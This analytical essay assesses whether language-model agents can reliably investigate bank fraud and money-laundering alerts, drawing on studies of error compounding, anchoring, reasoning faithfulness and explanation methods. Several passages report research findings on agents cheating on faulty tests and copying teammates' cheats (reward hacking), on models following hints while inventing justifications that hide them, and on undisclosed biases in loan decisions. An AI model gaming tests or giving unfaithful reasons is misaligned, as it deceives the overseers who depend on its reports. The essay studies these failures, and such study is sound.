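Another *Science* study avoids some of these problems. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested an OpenAI reasoning model partly on actual emergency department patients. The model matched doctors and often did better. In one case, it correctly suggested from the records that a history of lupus explained the patient's condition. But the hospital had already treated these patients, so the model worked from other people's records. Microsoft plans a study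 at the same hospital in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and physicians will assess them independently, but it has given no start date.

Another reason for caution in applying these results to banks is that models' training data probably contains far fewer worked examples of good money-laundering investigations than of difficult medical cases. Doctors publish such cases with the answers, while banks keep their investigations confidential.

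None of this shows that language models are unreliable at open-ended investigation in general. If they were bad at deciding what to look for and when to stop, they would not beat physicians by such margins, even in a simulation. The claim has to be limited to particular kinds of investigation, which may well include money laundering investigations.

### Unreliable compared with whom?

Studies of human professionals show that they do not always reach the same sound conclusion, yet people who call language models unreliable are often comparing them to a professional who does.

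In a noise audit, an organisation gives the same cases to several of its professionals separately and measures how far their answers differ. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe one at an insurance company in their book *Noise* (2021). Executives typically expect two professionals' judgments of the same case to differ by about 10%. At this company, the median difference between two underwriters setting a premium was 55% of their average, for example €800 and €1,400. The median was 43% for staff who estimated the cost of claims.

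People also disagree with themselves. Kahneman and three co-authors reported in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2016 that when pathologists judged the severity of the same biopsies twice, the correlation between their two ratings was only 0.61. The Princeton team measured a similar kind of consistency in agents, although the two scales are not comparable.

Similar audits of fraud or money-laundering investigators are hard to find. Neither *AMLBench* nor the card-fraud study gave its cases to human investigators. Of the 18 fraud sources in Gabani's July 2026 survey, only three had any evidence involving people or users. One appears to be the card-fraud study under an earlier name, and in its current version language models do the grading. Another tested phishing warnings on 750 people. Neither of these two studies measures how often two investigators reach the same decision on the same alert.

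So nobody yet knows whether an agent that misses a third of the relevant transfers is worse than the person it would replace. An experienced investigator with a week to spend on BadgerDAO would surely submit more than one relevant transfer, but an overloaded one with ten minutes might not open the case at all, as the HSBC penalty suggests. A fair comparison would give the agent and the investigator the same tools and as much time as the bank could realistically allow.

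Human disagreement has an advantage when investigators have different blind spots, because a launderer can't count on getting past whichever one picks up the case. But if many banks use the same model, a trick that works at one may work at all of them. Average error rates would not show this difference, since they could be the same for the investigators and the model.

### Why agreement with past decisions is not accuracy

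Vendors usually test an investigating agent by running it on old alerts and reporting how often it reaches the same decision as the bank's analysts. This is convenient because every bank records its analysts' decisions, while few have records of whether those decisions were correct. But the test can rank a less accurate agent above a more accurate one.

Suppose analysts get a share $a$ of alerts right and a model gets a share $m$ right, with only two possible answers and independent mistakes. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

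$$am+(1-a)(1-m)$$

If the analysts are right 80% of the time, three different systems would score as follows:

| System | Accuracy | Agreement with analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the analysts' decisions, including their mistakes | 80% | 100% |
| Right on 90% of alerts, with independent mistakes | 90% | 74% |
| Right on every alert | 100% | 80% |

The least accurate system scores highest by a wide margin, so a bank that chose the model with the highest agreement would get one that repeats the bank's own errors. The problem is worse where analysts close nearly everything. If they closed 95% of past alerts, a program that closed every alert unread would agree with them 95% of the time. If a bank's staff had cleared alerts without adequate review, an agent would score best by clearing the same alerts.

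Measuring agreement is still useful. A model that agrees with competent analysts only half the time on simple alerts probably has something wrong with it. The bank can give the cases on which they differ to experienced investigators who don't know which answer is the model's. It should include some cases on which the model and the analyst agreed, because both may have made the same mistake. For card payments, the bank can then check the results against what cardholders say. In laundering cases, the investigators' verdict is still an opinion, but they reach it with more time and care than went into the original.

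### What the fraud studies leave unmeasured

A bank needs to know more than an agent's accuracy to decide whether it can use it, so Gabani also looked for evidence about how the systems operate. None of the 18 fraud sources reported calibration, and none gave the time or the cost in money per decision. One reported how many tokens the system used, and one gave a running time for a whole batch of cases. Four of the 14 sources on content moderation, where similar systems screen online posts, reported something about speed or cost.

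The gap has some innocent explanations. One person did the survey and coded every source, and its counts stop at May 2026. It includes little about fraud inside banks because most published research comes from universities and telephone companies. Banks may have measured all of these things and kept the results private, since details of a fraud system help fraudsters. The survey therefore shows a lack of public evidence, not that the systems perform badly.

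Still, the missing figures would change decisions. With charts included, the card-fraud agents used at least 205,000 tokens per investigation on average. At that rate, the 5,795 alerts in the earlier example would take about 1.2 billion tokens, but the study does not give the prices needed to tell whether that is cheaper than 966 hours of analysts' time. Adding the charts nearly doubled token use on the first dataset and produced about four more correct verdicts out of 500. Speed matters less for a laundering case, where the bank has weeks, than for a payment on hold while the customer waits in the shop.

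Calibration is the most serious gap. A bank could accept an agent that fails badly in a few cases out of 24 if the agent reported low confidence in those cases, because a person could then take them over. GPT-6 Astra did not have to state its confidence in the cryptocurrency cases, so nobody knows whether it would have been less confident in its 648 transfers in the Bitpoint case than in its 45 in the Uranium Finance case.

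## How errors arise and spread in a long chain of reasoning

An agent investigating a case takes many steps before it reaches a verdict, and most of them build on earlier ones. If it misreads a date in the third step, it may fetch the wrong week's purchases in the fourth and close the case based on those purchases in the twentieth.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose an investigation takes twenty steps and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time. If any mistake ruins the case and the steps are independent, the chance of getting the whole case right is

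$$0.98^{20}\approx0.67$$

If checks catch half of the errors, the error rate falls to 1% a step and the chance of success rises to $0.99^{20}\approx0.82$.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around. An agent with step accuracy $p$ has a probability $s$ of finishing a task of length

$$H=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

without a mistake. For an even chance of success, an agent that is right 98% of the time can manage about 34 steps, one at 99% can manage 69, and one at 99.9% can manage 693. A gain of less than two percentage points, which would barely show in a test of single steps, makes the feasible task twenty times longer.

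### Harmless mistakes and repaired ones

Some mistakes do no damage, and agents repair many others. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,403 errors that agents made while browsing the web and editing documents. The agents repaired 725 of them without help, typically within two or three steps. One agent typed an airport code into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, noticed a step later and went back to the airline's site.

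Agents completed 60% of tasks when they repaired all their errors, 18% when they repaired only some, and 21% when they repaired none. These figures don't prove that repair causes success, because easy tasks probably make both more likely. The models are also old, and current ones may well do better. On the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64% of its errors, compared with 44% for its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

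An agent can see on the screen that it has typed into the wrong box, but it may get no such signal when it wrongly decides that checking a customer's last month of payments is enough.

### Experiments on long tasks

The formula also assumes that accuracy stays the same from the first step to the last. To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of 100 common words. On each turn, the model was given one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning, and all but the smallest models almost always got the first turn right. But when the models answered without reasoning first, even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on.

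Part of the decline came from the growing length of the conversation, and part from the models' own mistakes. The team separated the two by rewriting the history to make a chosen share of the earlier answers wrong. The more wrong answers the history contained, the worse the models did on turn 100, including the larger ones. This is likely because a model trained to continue text will continue error-filled text with more errors.

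Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove it. Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in a single turn. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add up 120. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about 99.99% accuracy per step.

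These results bear on a dispute from 2025. Apple researchers reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models broke down as puzzles became longer, and they took this as a limit on the models' ability to reason. Sinha and colleagues replied that the models followed the right plan for many steps before making a mistake, so they failed at carrying out the plan. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan also disputed the Apple paper's conclusion, describing the breakdown as an "agentic gap" rather than a failure of reasoning. AI systems now find long mathematical proofs in which every step must be correct, so length alone no longer makes them fail.

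Even a fairly small model can now carry out a long procedure exactly. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b compute an MD5 hash, a 32-character code calculated from a text, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. If each call independently had a 99% chance of being right, about 14% of runs would succeed. The model got the code right in 21 of 34 finished runs, or 62%. Another 71 sessions ended without an answer, many because the model looped or stopped early. A bank would at least notice this kind of failure. Counting those sessions, some of which were aborted development runs, the success rate was 20%.

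Errors can be harder to notice when models edit office documents. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave models pairs of edits that should cancel out, such as splitting an accounting ledger into files by type of expense and then merging them again. After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had lost or corrupted 25% of the content on average. About 80% of the damage came from pairs of edits that each lowered the document's score by at least ten points, while other edits left the document almost perfect. A manager who spot-checked a few edits could easily miss the bad ones.

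Scores on short tests were poor predictors of scores on long ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits, but after twenty, GPT-5 scored 48% and Kimi K2.5 scored 64%. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the experiment as a stress test with little checking between steps, and notes that deployed systems can add checks. OpenAI's models improved from 15% to 71% in 16 months, so the 25% loss probably overstates the problem for the newest models.

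*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) finds that inserting extra text into a conversation harms a model's ability to count its own progress much more than its work on the current item. An agent reading long account files might similarly lose track of which accounts it has already checked. *LEAD* (2026) argues that models need to split long tasks into parts, and that checking a few steps ahead helps them recover from mistakes.

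### When the record is wrong

An agent usually learns what it has done from a record of its earlier actions, so a false entry can mislead it long after the mistake. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) paused agents that had entered a wrong value in a plan, edited the record and let another model continue. With a note explaining the mistake and giving the right value, the new model got 66% of the next entries right, compared with 51% with an empty note. When the researchers instead edited the record to show that the agent had entered the right value, but left the wrong one in the plan, accuracy fell from 50% to 44%.

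In a second test, the record included a message about a change that had not gone through. The new model completed 28% of tasks when the message was a false report of success and 45% when it was an accurate report of failure. At a bank, the equivalent of the false report would be a log entry that an agent had blocked a stolen card when the card still worked.

Handing work from one agent to another can hide errors too. In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a single agent that ran into a blocked web page answered 73% of questions correctly. When one agent delegated the searching to others, accuracy was 52% to 54%. The delegating agent saw only the searchers' final reports, so it may not have known that a source was missing.

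### Different runs and different orders

Running the same agent again can change the outcome, especially when the instructions are vague. In one condition of *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on underspecified tasks, a GPT model succeeded at least once in three runs on 49% of tasks but all three times on only 25.5%. But the runs were far from independent. If every task had the same chance of success on every run, that chance would be about 20%, and the agent would have succeeded all three times on under 1% of tasks, so it must have been reliable on some tasks and almost always failed on others.

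*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) traces 60% of the divergence between runs to the first two steps and finds that ambiguous instructions matter more than the choice of model. A bank could therefore reduce variation with fairly little effort by specifying what an agent must look up first.

The order of the evidence also matters. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) had ten models answer questions about fictional people and events by searching a small set of documents. The first page of results always contained one document supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer. Putting the misleading document first made nine of the models more likely to give the wrong answer, by 8 to 66 percentage points. The result for the tenth was unclear because of missing responses. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start,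 order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten.

Claude Opus 5 never gave the wrong answer in the 58 trials in which it opened the document supporting the right one, but did so in 43% of the trials in which it didn't open it. GPT-5.6 Sol opened that document in almost every trial and still gave the wrong answer in 69% of those trials. Making an agent read more might therefore help Claude Opus 5 but not GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had only three searches or document openings per question, which probably gave the first result more influence than it would have in a full investigation.

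### Anchoring on the alert

An investigator starts from an alert, which deserves some weight because, in the earlier invented example, it raises the chance of fraud from 0.1% to 13.8%. Anchoring is the mistake of staying too close to that first impression when later evidence points the other way.

In a similar test, Xiao and Yu had the user suggest a wrong hypothesis. This cut GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 42 percentage points but did not lower Claude Opus 5's. GPT-5.6 Sol's searches also turned up opposing evidence much less often.

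Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, gave eight models texts to grade and showed them an earlier score for each. The score was random and always below the pass mark, but it lowered the grades of seven of the eight models, by up to 0.7 points out of 5. On real classification data from industry, a wrong earlier label flipped 10% of the judgements that a model otherwise got right and blocked 48% of the corrections it would otherwise have made. Telling the model to disregard the earlier score did not reduce the effect on numerical grades.

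If a similar agent would otherwise clear all 4,995 false alarms in the example, a 10% flip rate would leave about 500 honest customers under suspicion. This figure is only illustrative, because the models in the study are old and nobody seems to have published the same test on real fraud alerts. A bank could run this test on its own past alerts, once with the classifier's score hidden and once with it shown.

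### Mistakes that come back the same

In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times on each of 50 real software bugs. GPT-5 submitted a fix every time, but only 44% of its fixes passed the tests. On 19 bugs, all five fixes failed. The five failed fixes for a bug resembled one another much more than fixes for different bugs did. Some resemblance is inevitable because they deal with the same code, but Mehta concludes that the model repeatedly misread the problem in the same way.

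Pai and Xian found that the model skipped the same eight rounds of the calculation, 40 to 47, in seven long runs but in none of the successful runs.

Agreement between runs can be misleading. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) finds that consistent behaviour generally goes with correct answers, but not on hard questions. On those questions, models behaved consistently in 61 cases, of which 52 were scored as wrong. About 30% of the 52 were correct answers in different words, but more than half of the 61 were still consistently wrong.

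Mehta's second experiment is more worrying for a bank, where most alerts are false. He repaired the bugs before the models started, so the right response was to change nothing. Every model still edited the correct code in 60% to 90% of its runs. An agent with the same tendency might find something suspicious in an honest customer's account simply because someone asked it to investigate.

### Voting and second opinions

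Voting among several runs removes random slips but not repeated mistakes, as the earlier comparison of two agents showed. Pai and Xian's experiment had both kinds of error. When they used language models for the arithmetic as well, a vote among three answers corrected most of the slips. But even perfect arithmetic could not correct a run in which the model in charge had carried forward a wrong number. On GPT-5's 19 hopeless bugs, a vote among the five runs would have chosen a wrong fix every time.

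A second model can help only if it makes different mistakes. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so a bank can't multiply their error rates to estimate how often both will fail. Using another company's model may not be enough either. Mehta's reported overlap implies that Llama 4 failed all five runs on about 17 of the 19 bugs that GPT-5 also failed every time. Llama 4 failed all five runs on 33 of the 50 bugs, so chance alone would give an overlap of 12 or 13. Some bugs are also hard for any model, which would make two models fail together even if they had learned from entirely different data.

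A second checker helps less if it tends to miss the same kinds of errors as the first. In the twenty-step example, suppose half of the errors are slips and half are misreadings, and that a checking model catches 90% of the slips but only 10% of the misreadings. It catches half of all errors, so the chance of success rises from 67% to 82%, as before. If a second checker also caught half of the remaining errors, success would reach 90%. But nine in ten of those errors are misreadings, so a second checker with the same catch rates would raise success to only 85%.

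*AgentProcessBench* (2026) reports that models reviewing an agent's work get worse at locating the first mistake as the run gets longer.

### Agents that copy shortcuts

Agents in one pipeline can also learn bad behavior from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so agents could pass it only by cheating. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. In some conditions, agents could also read a file of their teammates' submissions, each marked by software as accepted or rejected.

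When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. Among those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A bank that tested such agents one at a time would badly underestimate how often they cheat when working together. Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them.

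When another model reviewed the submissions, it approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked well if it came early. After the warning, 20% of agents still cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record already showed it as accepted.

Many fraud systems keep a similar shared record of past cases for agents to consult. Suppose one agent closes alerts without opening the customer's file, and the system records those cases as properly closed. Other agents that retrieve them could learn the same shortcut. They would probably have less reason to cheat than the agents in Vaid's experiments, where honest work could never pass the test. Cheating also didn't always carry over to new work. In networks of 256 agents, it spread between neighbours on the first problem, but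 none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

Vaid leaves open whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop the copying. Pakhomov and colleagues' results suggest that any deletion should be done carefully, since agents recovered better when the record described a mistake truthfully than when it hid one. The two findings are compatible if the record explains what went wrong without including a working shortcut. Vaid proposes marking work as accepted only after it passes tests the agents can't see. A bank could approximate this in card fraud cases by waiting to hear from the cardholder, but it couldn't do so in laundering cases.

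## Whether the reasons a model gives are the reasons it used

The file on a money laundering alert has to justify the bank's decision to other people. A supervisor may review it, a court may rely on it, and a customer whose account the bank has blocked will want an explanation, which the law may entitle them to. Because the bank seldom learns whether it decided correctly, these people have little besides the file to judge the decision by. A language model can write fluent reasons for almost any decision, so the bank needs to know whether those reasons produced the decision.

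### Plausible, supported and faithful

An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader, supported if the evidence it cites backs it up, and faithful if it describes what produced the answer. Suppose an agent closes the alert on the €40,000 deposit, explaining that the family sold a car collection and citing a sales contract. This explanation is plausible, and it is also supported if the contract exists and gives the right names and sum. But it is unfaithful if the agent would have closed the alert without the contract, for example because the classifier had given the deposit a low score.

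*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a plausible but wrong explanation. A model analysing computer code claimed that null characters hidden in a text would make the program reserve too little memory, which an attacker could exploit. But the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character. Human reviewers rejected the analysis, while a jury of three OpenAI models unanimously accepted it, even though they had the code and a reference answer. Across the whole test, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect, so a bank can't assume that a second model will spot a bad argument by reading it.

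Support may be enough when the evidence justifies only one verdict. If the contract and the buyer's payment prove the sale, the bank should close the alert, whatever the agent's actual reasons were. Faithfulness matters more when the same evidence could justify either verdict, as it often can when the question is whether the bank has "reason to suspect" a crime. The agent could then base its decision on something else, such as the customer's name, and still cite accurate evidence.

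### Changing one thing at a time

The standard test of faithfulness is to ask a model the same question twice with one factor changed. If the answer changes consistently with the factor, the factor influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention it. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be self-consistent, describes a version that starts from the explanation, in which researchers change the factor given as decisive in the model's reasoning and check whether its behaviour changes accordingly. For example, if the model gave the sales contract as the decisive factor, a bank could delete the contract and run the case again.

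Researchers can also alter the reasoning itself. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes tests that insert mistakes into the reasoning, rephrase it or replace it with meaningless filler. If the model gives the same answer with the filler, it probably didn't need the reasoning.

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues added biases to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority figure. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the biases systematically shifted the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention the biases.

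Anthropic repeated the test on models trained to reason before answering, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). It added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

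In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to choose those answers more than 99% of the time but mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time in most test settings. They often made up a justification, such as a long argument that fish causes cancer. Anthropic cautions that its questions were easy enough to answer without written reasoning, and that a model may be unable to leave out its real reasons on harder tasks.

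Young gave similar hints to 12 open-weight models. When a hint influenced an answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged it 39.7% to 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. The rate for DeepSeek R1 was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, and his definition of acknowledgement was broader.

Measured faithfulness depends heavily on how acknowledgement is defined. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Young found acknowledgement in 97.3% of cases using a method that accepted any matching phrase, but in only 53.9% when a model judged whether the answer depended on the hint. A single percentage is therefore not a sound measure of the faithfulness of language models.

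*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might prompt a model to reconsider an option and find a good argument for it, and that argument would then be part of what produced the answer. But if the hint was an earlier analyst's verdict, a bank would still want to know about it.

### What reaches the file

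Models often mention a hint in their reasoning but leave it out of the final answer. Using a rough keyword search, Young found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that hints had influenced. In 55.4% of them, only the reasoning mentioned the hint, and in 11.8%, neither the reasoning nor the answer did. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the influence about two-thirds of the time.

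A bank should therefore keep the reasoning along with the report, though some providers release only a summary of it. Li and colleagues warn that a summary can remove the hesitations and corrections a reviewer needs, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

Most of what an investigating agent learns comes from documents and database queries, and models seem to disclose the influence of these sources less often than that of the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, using questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They added text that revealed the user's preferences, such as the user's emails, and put the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

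If a share $f$ of answers follow the user's preference, and the reasoning records the decision to do so in a share $r$ of those, the share of all answers that follow it silently is

$$f(1-r)$$

With $f=0.5$ and $r=0.4$, for example, the silent share is 30%. For every model, this share was higher when the preference came through a tool, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

Telling the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information narrowed the gap for seven models and widened it for four. For the three Qwen models, the gap narrowed mainly because they became less open about preferences in the user's message. A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, tried to detect which answers had followed a preference. Reading the reasoning helped it slightly when the preference was in the user's message, but had no detectable benefit when the preference came through a tool.

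These were matters of opinion, and the researchers wrote the tool calls themselves, so the effect may differ when an agent gathers facts about an account. A bank could test this by adding an irrelevant remark to a retrieved customer file and checking whether the verdict changes.

### One sentence in a loan application

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one and gave its debt-to-income ratio as the reason. It approved the other, with the explanation that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. A supervisor who read only one of the files would find an accurate figure and a sensible argument.

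A difference in one such pair could be chance, since a model may answer differently on another run. The team therefore compared 2,500 pairs and counted the changes in each direction, which should roughly balance if they are random. Applicants from minority religions were approved 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 92 approvals. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

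The team automated the search for such hidden factors. One language model reads a few applications and suggests factors that might affect the decision. Software then tests each suggestion by creating paired versions of many applications. A factor counts as hidden if it has a statistically significant effect but the model cites it in at most 30% of the decisions that changed.

In tests on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions, all seven models were influenced by factors missing from their stated reasons, with effects of about 1.5 to 6 percentage points. The gender effects favoured women and the ethnic effects favoured minorities. Two models also approved more loans when the application was written formally. A fraud-detection agent with the same tendency could harm an honest customer who explains a deposit clumsily.

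Changing only one factor is difficult, and the team discarded 42% of the suggested factors because the rewriting might have changed something else too. The search also can't find a factor that no human or model suggests.

### The money-laundering triage study

Torres and colleagues built tests of this kind into a system that triages alerts. For example, a rule might flag a restaurant owner's four cash deposits of $9,500 in a week as possible structuring.

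Software first assembles an evidence bundle containing the transactions, the customer's profile, the rule that raised the alert, the bank's policy on structuring, and similar past cases. It leaves out near-duplicates, outdated policies and anything the user has no right to see. The model uses the bundle to recommend dismissing, monitoring or escalating the alert, and gives its confidence and reasons. It must cite evidence in every paragraph and list contradicting or missing evidence separately.

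Next, a verifier checks that every cited item exists and that amounts and dates match. If the model wrote that the deposits came to $48,000 instead of $38,000, the verifier would send the error back to be corrected.

The last stage is a counterfactual check, which tests what would happen if the facts were different. If the model called structuring decisive, it might propose a version of the case in which the owner deposits the $38,000 all at once. A separate set of rules or a small scoring model must confirm that the change affects the risk. The system then runs the model on the altered case and checks that its reasons and citations fit the new facts. The system can also remove an important piece of evidence to see whether the model still relies on it.

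Torres and colleagues tested the system on artificial alerts modelled on data from the Danish bank Spar Nord, and on simulated transaction networks. Precision, recall and F1 refer to the decision to escalate.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Valid citations | Faithfulness when evidence is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.29 | – | – |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.51 | – | – |
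| Graph model, which learns from who pays whom | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.56 | – | – |
| Language model alone | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 62% | 0.39 |
| Language model with retrieved evidence | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 96% | 0.57 |
| The same with counterfactual checks | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 98% | 0.76 |

The language model alone did worse than gradient-boosted trees, much as in the card-fraud tests. Retrieval produced most of the gain in accuracy, some of which may have come from seeing the outcomes of similar past cases. Such outcomes accounted for much of the improvement when Tan and colleagues gave models labelled card payments. Counterfactual checks added little accuracy but improved faithfulness considerably. The rates of inconsistent figures and invented policy fell from 11% and 14% for the model alone to 3% and 2% for the full system.

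The verifier rejects citations to items that don't exist, which makes the 98% for citations less impressive. A stricter measure checks whether the cited item contains the names and figures in the sentence. On that measure, the model alone scored 54% and the full system scored 88%. This still doesn't test the inference, so "The owner deposited $38,000, which proves money laundering" would pass if the cited item contained that amount.

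The faithfulness score has a similar weakness, because the full system corrects itself with much the same test that Torres and colleagues use to grade it. A score of 0.76 also means the model failed to respond properly in about a quarter of the tests.

A model may fail this kind of test even if it reported its reasons accurately. If the deposits and a payment to a sanctioned company would each justify escalation, the model should still escalate when the bank removes only one of them from the case. Its verdict should change only when the bank removes both.

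The study does not name the language models it used or give confidence intervals. Its data are artificial, and no experienced investigators judged the written reasons. It is good evidence that a bank can build such checks, but much weaker evidence of how well they would work on real customers.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Anyone could add up the 21 factors in Burgess's parole table and see why a prisoner got his score, so the table needed no separate explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use models people can follow in this way, and that explaining an opaque model afterwards is likely to perpetuate bad practice. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that it's unclear whether such decisions ever need an opaque model, and that most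 people never try to build an equally accurate interpretable one.

Gradient-boosted trees are hard to follow because a score may be the sum of the outputs of hundreds of small trees. Banks often explain these scores with SHAP, a method that divides a score among the input fields. Each field's share is how much adding it changes the score, averaged over every possible order of adding the fields.

Suppose a typical payment scores 0.01. An unusual distance from home would raise that to 0.11, an unusual amount would raise it to 0.05, and both together would raise it to 0.61. Distance then receives

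$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.11-0.01)+\tfrac{1}{2}(0.61-0.05)=0.33$$

and the amount receives 0.27. The two add up to the full increase of 0.60, but they hide the fact that neither field would have mattered much without the other. The result also depends on which payments the software uses as typical. LIME, another common method, fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one case, and *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) notes concerns about its stability. The same paper describes institutions that use language models to turn SHAP values into prose, which creates another chance for the explanation to depart from the calculation.

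SHAP can also test what a language model says about itself. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) had four small models predict outcomes such as bankruptcy from financial tables, and asked each model whether each numerical field had a positive, negative or neutral effect. Even when the models had to give a rationale, their answers matched the SHAP results only 29% to 57% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. The team suspects that the models judged fields by their names, such as "profit". These models are old, and they described each field's general effect rather than explaining a particular decision. Still, *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) sensibly treats such explanations as claims to check.

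Rudin's advice is persuasive for scoring if an interpretable model is as accurate on the bank's own data. But a method can be easy to understand and still be wrong, as Robodebt's averaging was. Her advice is also hard to apply to the investigation itself, because reading a sales contract and deciding what to check next can't be reduced to a table of points. For that work, the bank has to choose between a language model and a person, and it can't see directly how either reaches a verdict.

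### People's reasons

Defenders of language models reply that people also reconstruct their reasons afterwards. An investigator who closes an alert late in the day is unlikely to write that they were tired. Few judges would mention tiredness in a judgment, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list it among the influences on them.

Supervisors and courts already rely on written reasons without seeing what caused them, and they test those reasons against the evidence. They can do the same with a model's report, which is a good reason not to demand a complete account of the model's inner workings before using it.

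But it doesn't excuse a hidden factor that changes decisions about customers. Bias in a model affects every case the bank gives it, rather than just one investigator's cases. A supervisor can also question an investigator, who may admit to having been unsure or in a hurry. Asking a model why it closed an alert produces another explanation that needs testing.

That testing is much easier with a model than with a person. A model has no memory of earlier runs, so the bank can run it on thousands of pairs of alerts that differ only in the customer's name and count how often the verdict changes in each direction. An investigator would recognise a file the second time, so the bank would have to give matched files to different people and separate the effect of their prejudices from their ordinary disagreements.

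## Dividing the work between software, language models and people

The argument about language models ends in advice to keep them out of open-ended judgements in serious decisions, or to limit them there. A designer who follows this advice literally may restrict the model in the wrong steps of the pipeline. Deciding which record to look up next is open-ended, but a poor choice often wastes only one query. A mistake in closing a money laundering alert may never be found, even though that step is structured and only requires picking from a short list of outcomes.

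### Four questions about each step

A bank can divide the work better by asking four questions about each step.

1. Can it check the output cheaply? If so, it can use a worker that often fails, because it can throw the failures away.
2. Can it undo the action? If so, it can act first and correct mistakes as they come to light.
3. Does it have labelled cases? If it has many, a trained classifier will probably do the step better and faster than a prompted language model.
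4. Does the step need facts that nobody listed in advance? If so, a rule or classifier can't do it alone, which leaves a language model or a person.

| Step | Cheap check | Can be undone | Labels | Unlisted facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring a card payment | Yes, through later disputes | Mostly | Many | Rarely |
| Reading an invoice | Yes, against the page | Yes | Easy to make | No |
| Choosing the next record to look up | Partly | Yes, with another query | Few | Yes |
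| Blocking a card | Yes, by asking the cardholder | Mostly | Many | Sometimes |
| Closing a laundering alert | No | In theory | Mostly analysts' past decisions | Often |
| Reporting a customer to the authorities | No | No | Few | Often |

The distinction between structured and open-ended tasks roughly covers the last two questions, but the first two mostly determine how much authority a step should have. The bank should limit the authority of whoever makes a decision, including overloaded staff, if it can't check the decision easily or undo it.

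A bank can also change some of the answers, for example by requiring a quotation for every figure, which makes a reading easier to check, or by holding a payment for an hour instead of refusing it.

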